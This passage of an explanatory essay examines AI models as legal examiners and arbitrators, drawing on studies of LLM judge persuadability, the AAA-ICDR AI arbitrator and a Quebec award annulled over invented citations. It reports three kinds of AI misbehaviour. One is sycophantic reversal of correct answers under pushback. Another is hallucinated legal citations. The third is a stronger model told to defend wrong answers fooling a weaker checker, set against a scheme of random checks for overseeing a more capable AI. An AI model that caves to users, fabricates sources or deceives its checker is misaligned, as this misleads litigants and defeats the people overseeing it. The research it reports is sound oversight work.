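The one-sided test most closely resembles a hearing at which only the landlord has a lawyer. In that test, the choice of model and the form of the conversation both greatly affect the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer in 11% of cases when it only read the opposing argument, but in 55% when the conversation included its own earlier answer and the user then argued against it. GPT-5.1 was slightly less likely to change its answer in the second situation than in the first. Suttle and Lillis attribute Claude's behaviour to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the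 user, which training for helpfulness can produce. An AI examiner that announced a provisional finding might likewise abandon it when the landlord's lawyer objected, even if the finding was right.

### Better law or better writing?

A judge is not at fault for being swayed by the better advocate if that advocate has found a legal point the judge would otherwise have missed. Suttle and Lillis therefore tried to separate legal content from rhetoric. In one test, an advocate model with a summary of the arguments from the real appeal argued against a copy of itself without the summary. The version with the summary won more often in all eight pairings of advocate and judge, with win rates from 51% to 68%. The summary helped GPT-4o, the weaker advocate, more than GPT-5.1. However, giving it to every advocate did not make any judge significantly less persuadable.

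They also compared the three legal systems. In 34 of 40 comparisons, the judges were less persuadable in the Irish cases than in the American ones. Models probably know American law best and Irish law least, so if style alone persuaded them, one might expect it to work best in the Irish cases. The result suggests that legal content mattered, though the differences between countries were statistically significant in only 13 of the 40 comparisons.

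The AI judges may also have responded to qualities that lawyers don't value. Two law graduates read 180 pairs of arguments and chose the argument in each pair that was more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on only 100 pairs. Both graduates rated GPT-5.1 highest overall, as the AI judges did. The AI judges also consistently rated GPT-4o least persuasive, but neither graduate rated it lowest. Among the AI judges, four versions of the Qwen model favoured the advocate who made more points, while Gemini 3 Pro favoured the one who made fewer.

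Preferences like these could help repeat players. A landlord's lawyer who appears before the same model every week can learn which ways of arguing work best, or test drafts on a copy of the model, while the tenant gets only one attempt. But her case is missing far more legal content than any argument in this experiment. The advocates all knew the legal question and wrote competently, whereas she may not know that the boiler gives her a defence.

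Suttle and Lillis did not put the same arguments before human judges, so their results don't show whether using AI would make a court more or less persuadable. Newer models might also do better. But the third premise was false for every model they tested, and their experiment shows that a court would need to test a particular model before relying on it.

### An arbitrator that needs both parties' consent

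One organisation has begun to offer an AI decision-maker to paying customers. In arbitration, the parties agree to let a private person decide their dispute instead of a court. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association and its international branch opened an AI arbitrator to construction disputes, AAA-ICDR (2025) announced. The service accepts only cases with two parties and no live witnesses, and both parties must agree to use it. Georgetown Law's *AI Arbitration* and the announcement describe the main steps:

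1. The claimant files the case on a platform, and the other party responds.
2. The system extracts the claims, organises the submissions and summarises the case.
3. The parties check whether the system has understood their submissions.
4. The system drafts an award based on the evidence and the law.
5. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes or rejects it if necessary, and signs the final award.

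The law firm KJK (2026) notes that the human arbitrator remains responsible for the outcome. Another firm, Faegre Drinker, reports that the developers trained the system on arbitrators' reasoning in more than 1,500 construction cases, and that decisions in the Association's early tests were 20–25% faster and cost at least 35% less.

Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the system had not issued any awards as of March 2026, partly because both sides have to agree to use it. There were therefore no real decisions by which to judge its accuracy. The consent rule also limits what the system can do about unequal advocacy, since a party who expects to benefit from a better lawyer can refuse to use it.

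Having the parties check the summary is a sensible safeguard, but it depends on their ability to spot errors. A building company's lawyer will notice if the summary leaves out a clause, while a homeowner acting alone may not. The parties also still do the investigating, because the system works from the documents it receives and would not request a repair log that neither side had submitted.

A human signature is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds. In Quebec, a human arbitrator dismissed a clinic's claim for about 1.2 million Canadian dollars against a public health institution as too late, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz. An AI tool had invented every legal citation in his award. The Quebec Superior Court annulled the award in April 2026, in what Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls the first publicly reported case of its kind.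 Law360's *AI Hallucinations Kill Montreal Arbitrator's Decision* (2026) reports that the parties had 60 days to choose a new arbitrator.

The court did not ban arbitrators from using AI. Taylor Wessing (2026) explains that an award may stand if AI played only a minimal or secondary part, but in this case the invented sources formed the core of the reasoning. Simson (2026), in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, asks how anyone could detect overreliance on AI if the citations were real. An arbitrator who signs a well-written AI draft after a quick read leaves no obvious trace of having relied on it. Decision-makers can also rely too heavily on other people's work without AI, as the second investigating judge at Outreau did by issuing an order copied almost entirely from the prosecutor.

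### When one examiner hears every case

Checking matters more for an AI examiner than for a human one, because a whole court system might use the same model. Suppose a hundred human judges together would get 500 of 10,000 eviction cases wrong, and one AI system would also get 500 wrong. The human judges' mistakes would probably be spread over many kinds of case, while the AI system might wrongly rule against every tenant who had complained in person instead of in writing. Appealing to another copy of the model would not help those tenants. A repeated mistake has the advantage that researchers can look for it with invented cases and developers can correct it everywhere at once, but it will keep harming the same group of people until someone finds it.

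One remedy is to use several different examiners. If three examiners are each wrong 10% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is still wrong 10% of the time. Choi, cited by Posner and Saran, found that different models often disagree on legal questions, but that repeated answers from one model do not vary the way different people's answers do. A panel should therefore consist of different models. That may still not be enough, since Suttle and Lillis's judges came from several companies and all rated GPT-4o's arguments poorly.

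A person could also check parts of the examiner's report. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, study how someone with limited time and knowledge can verify a claim by a much more capable AI. The person makes a series of small checks, accepts the claim after enough succeed and rejects it if any fails. Choosing the checks at random prevents the AI from steering the person away from its mistakes.

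Suppose an examiner's report contains 40 findings, each with a source. If ten are false, a clerk who checks five at random has a 78% chance of catching at least one. If only one is false, the chance is 12.5%. More checks would catch more false findings, but each check is also another chance for the clerk to make a mistake. If the clerk carries out each check correctly 98% of the time and every mistake makes a true finding look false, an accurate report passes five checks 90% of the time but twenty checks only 67% of the time. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* shows when some number of checks can keep the risks of accepting a false report and rejecting an accurate one both acceptably low.

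The paper also tests a looser version in which one AI model questions another, without people or the prescribed random checks. On difficult science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 15% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's wrong initial answers and 67% of its right ones without any change. When the researchers told Sonnet to defend a wrong answer, it fooled Haiku 6% to 9% of the time. But on a much harder exam, Haiku accepted 32% of the wrong answers and only 25% of the right ones. A weaker checker can therefore stop being useful once the questions get hard enough.

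Checking an AI examiner's findings at random cannot reveal what it left out. A report that omits a repair log, for example, could pass every check. The parties are better able to notice an omission because they know what happened, but they need to see the report and the evidence behind it.

Online communities often deny people that opportunity, even with human examiners. In *From Inquisitorial to Adversarial*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) interviewed five volunteer moderators and seven users of the chat platform Discord about reports of harassment and other conflicts. The moderators mostly gathered the evidence themselves, which Wang and colleagues compare to inquisitorial procedure. One usually ignored any message marked as edited, although the sender might only have fixed a typo. Another said that the accused learned which rule they had broken but not which message had broken it, so they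 could hardly dispute the finding without first appealing.

Wang and colleagues propose adding adversarial elements while leaving the moderators in charge. Users would choose which parts of a private conversation to disclose, and moderators would need the reporting user's consent before contacting other people. Accused users would learn more about the case when this was unlikely to expose whoever reported them. The same approach could suit an AI examiner, which would still lead the inquiry but have to show the parties its evidence and answer their objections.

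Giving the parties more control also creates more opportunities for abuse. Users can forge screenshots, disclose only the messages that help them or ask for a sympathetic moderator. Wang and colleagues add that adversarial methods lead to accurate decisions only if both sides have equal access to tools for gathering and authenticating evidence. The landlord's lawyer would challenge every unfavourable finding in an AI examiner's report, while the tenant might read the same report without realising that the log was missing. She could use her right to challenge the report far better if the examiner first told her in plain words that her defence depends on what the landlord knew about the boiler.
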